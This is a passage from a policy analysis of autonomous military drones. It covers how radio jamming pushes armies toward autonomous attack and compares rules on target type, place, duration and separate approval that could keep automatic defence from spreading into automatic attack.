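Suppose a remotely piloted drone succeeds 80% of the time when its link holds (h = 80%). If jamming cuts one link in ten, an autonomous drone has to succeed more than 72% of the time to be worth using. If jamming cuts three links in four, that threshold falls to 20%. The formula leaves out the time a human needs to decide. It also counts only correct hits, so it ignores the risk that an autonomous drone may attack the wrong thing after losing its link, when a remotely piloted one may crash in a field.

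An operator can sometimes still choose the target despite jamming. If the operator can lock on to the target before the link fails, the drone can finish the attack alone, as the mass-produced Molniya does. Radio jamming doesn't affect a fibre-optic cable, but the cable adds weight and shortens the drone's range. Full autonomy has a clear advantage only when the link is likely to fail before the target comes into view.

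Armies also want to protect drone operators, whom the enemy hunts. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov said in 2025 that Ukraine wanted operators to fly battlefield drones from any city in the country, with autonomy to follow eventually. Remote control from a city protects the operator and keeps a person choosing targets, but it depends even more on a working link.

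If jamming is the main cause of automatic attack, tighter rules on automatic missile defence would do little to stop it. An army that automates a strike drone because of jamming also cannot justify doing so with the argument used for Phalanx, that nobody has time to decide.

### Barriers and the routes they close

A government that wants to keep automatic defence without letting it spread into attack could limit the targets, place or duration of automatic fire, or require separate approval for any offensive use. In the table, the target rule allows automatic fire only at weapons in flight, and the place rule allows it only close to a crewed ship or vehicle, or an occupied site.

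| Route | Target class | Place | Duration | Separate approval for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming rounds to launchers | Closes it | Closes it, unless the launcher is nearby | Little effect | Closes it unless officials approve |
| Fixed sites to uncrewed platforms sent forward | Stops attacks on vehicles and crewed aircraft, but not interception | Closes it | Limits exposure | Works only if a forward mission counts as attack |
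| Local to regional defence | Protects crewed aircraft if the system identifies them correctly | Closes it | Limits exposure | Little effect |
| Interceptor to strike drone | Closes it on paper, but software can change the target | Closes it for distant targets | Little effect | Works if new target software needs new approval |
| Harpy and similar weapons | Closes it | Closes it | Shortens the search | Closes it unless officials approve |

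The target rule does the most to stop automatic defence from spreading into automatic attack, and it would restrict defenders fairly little. Ships and batteries could still fire automatically at missiles and drones, and would need an operator's consent only for boats and crewed aircraft. The looser limit to "materiel targets" would close none of these routes to automatic attack, because launchers, radars, lorries and the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia are all materiel.

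A time limit works best for systems that stay switched on, such as a regional air defence. It hardly affects a strike drone, because a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 40 km in 24 minutes and could attack within a one-hour limit.

If separate approval covers only the airframe, its owner can later load software that recognises lorries instead of Shaheds. The approval should therefore also cover the list of targets, and lapse when anyone changes that list. Separate approval also works only in a country whose officials are willing to refuse it.

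A government could ignore any of these rules, and a breach could be hard to prove. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the target types only because the developers had left the computer unencrypted, which is an easy mistake to correct.
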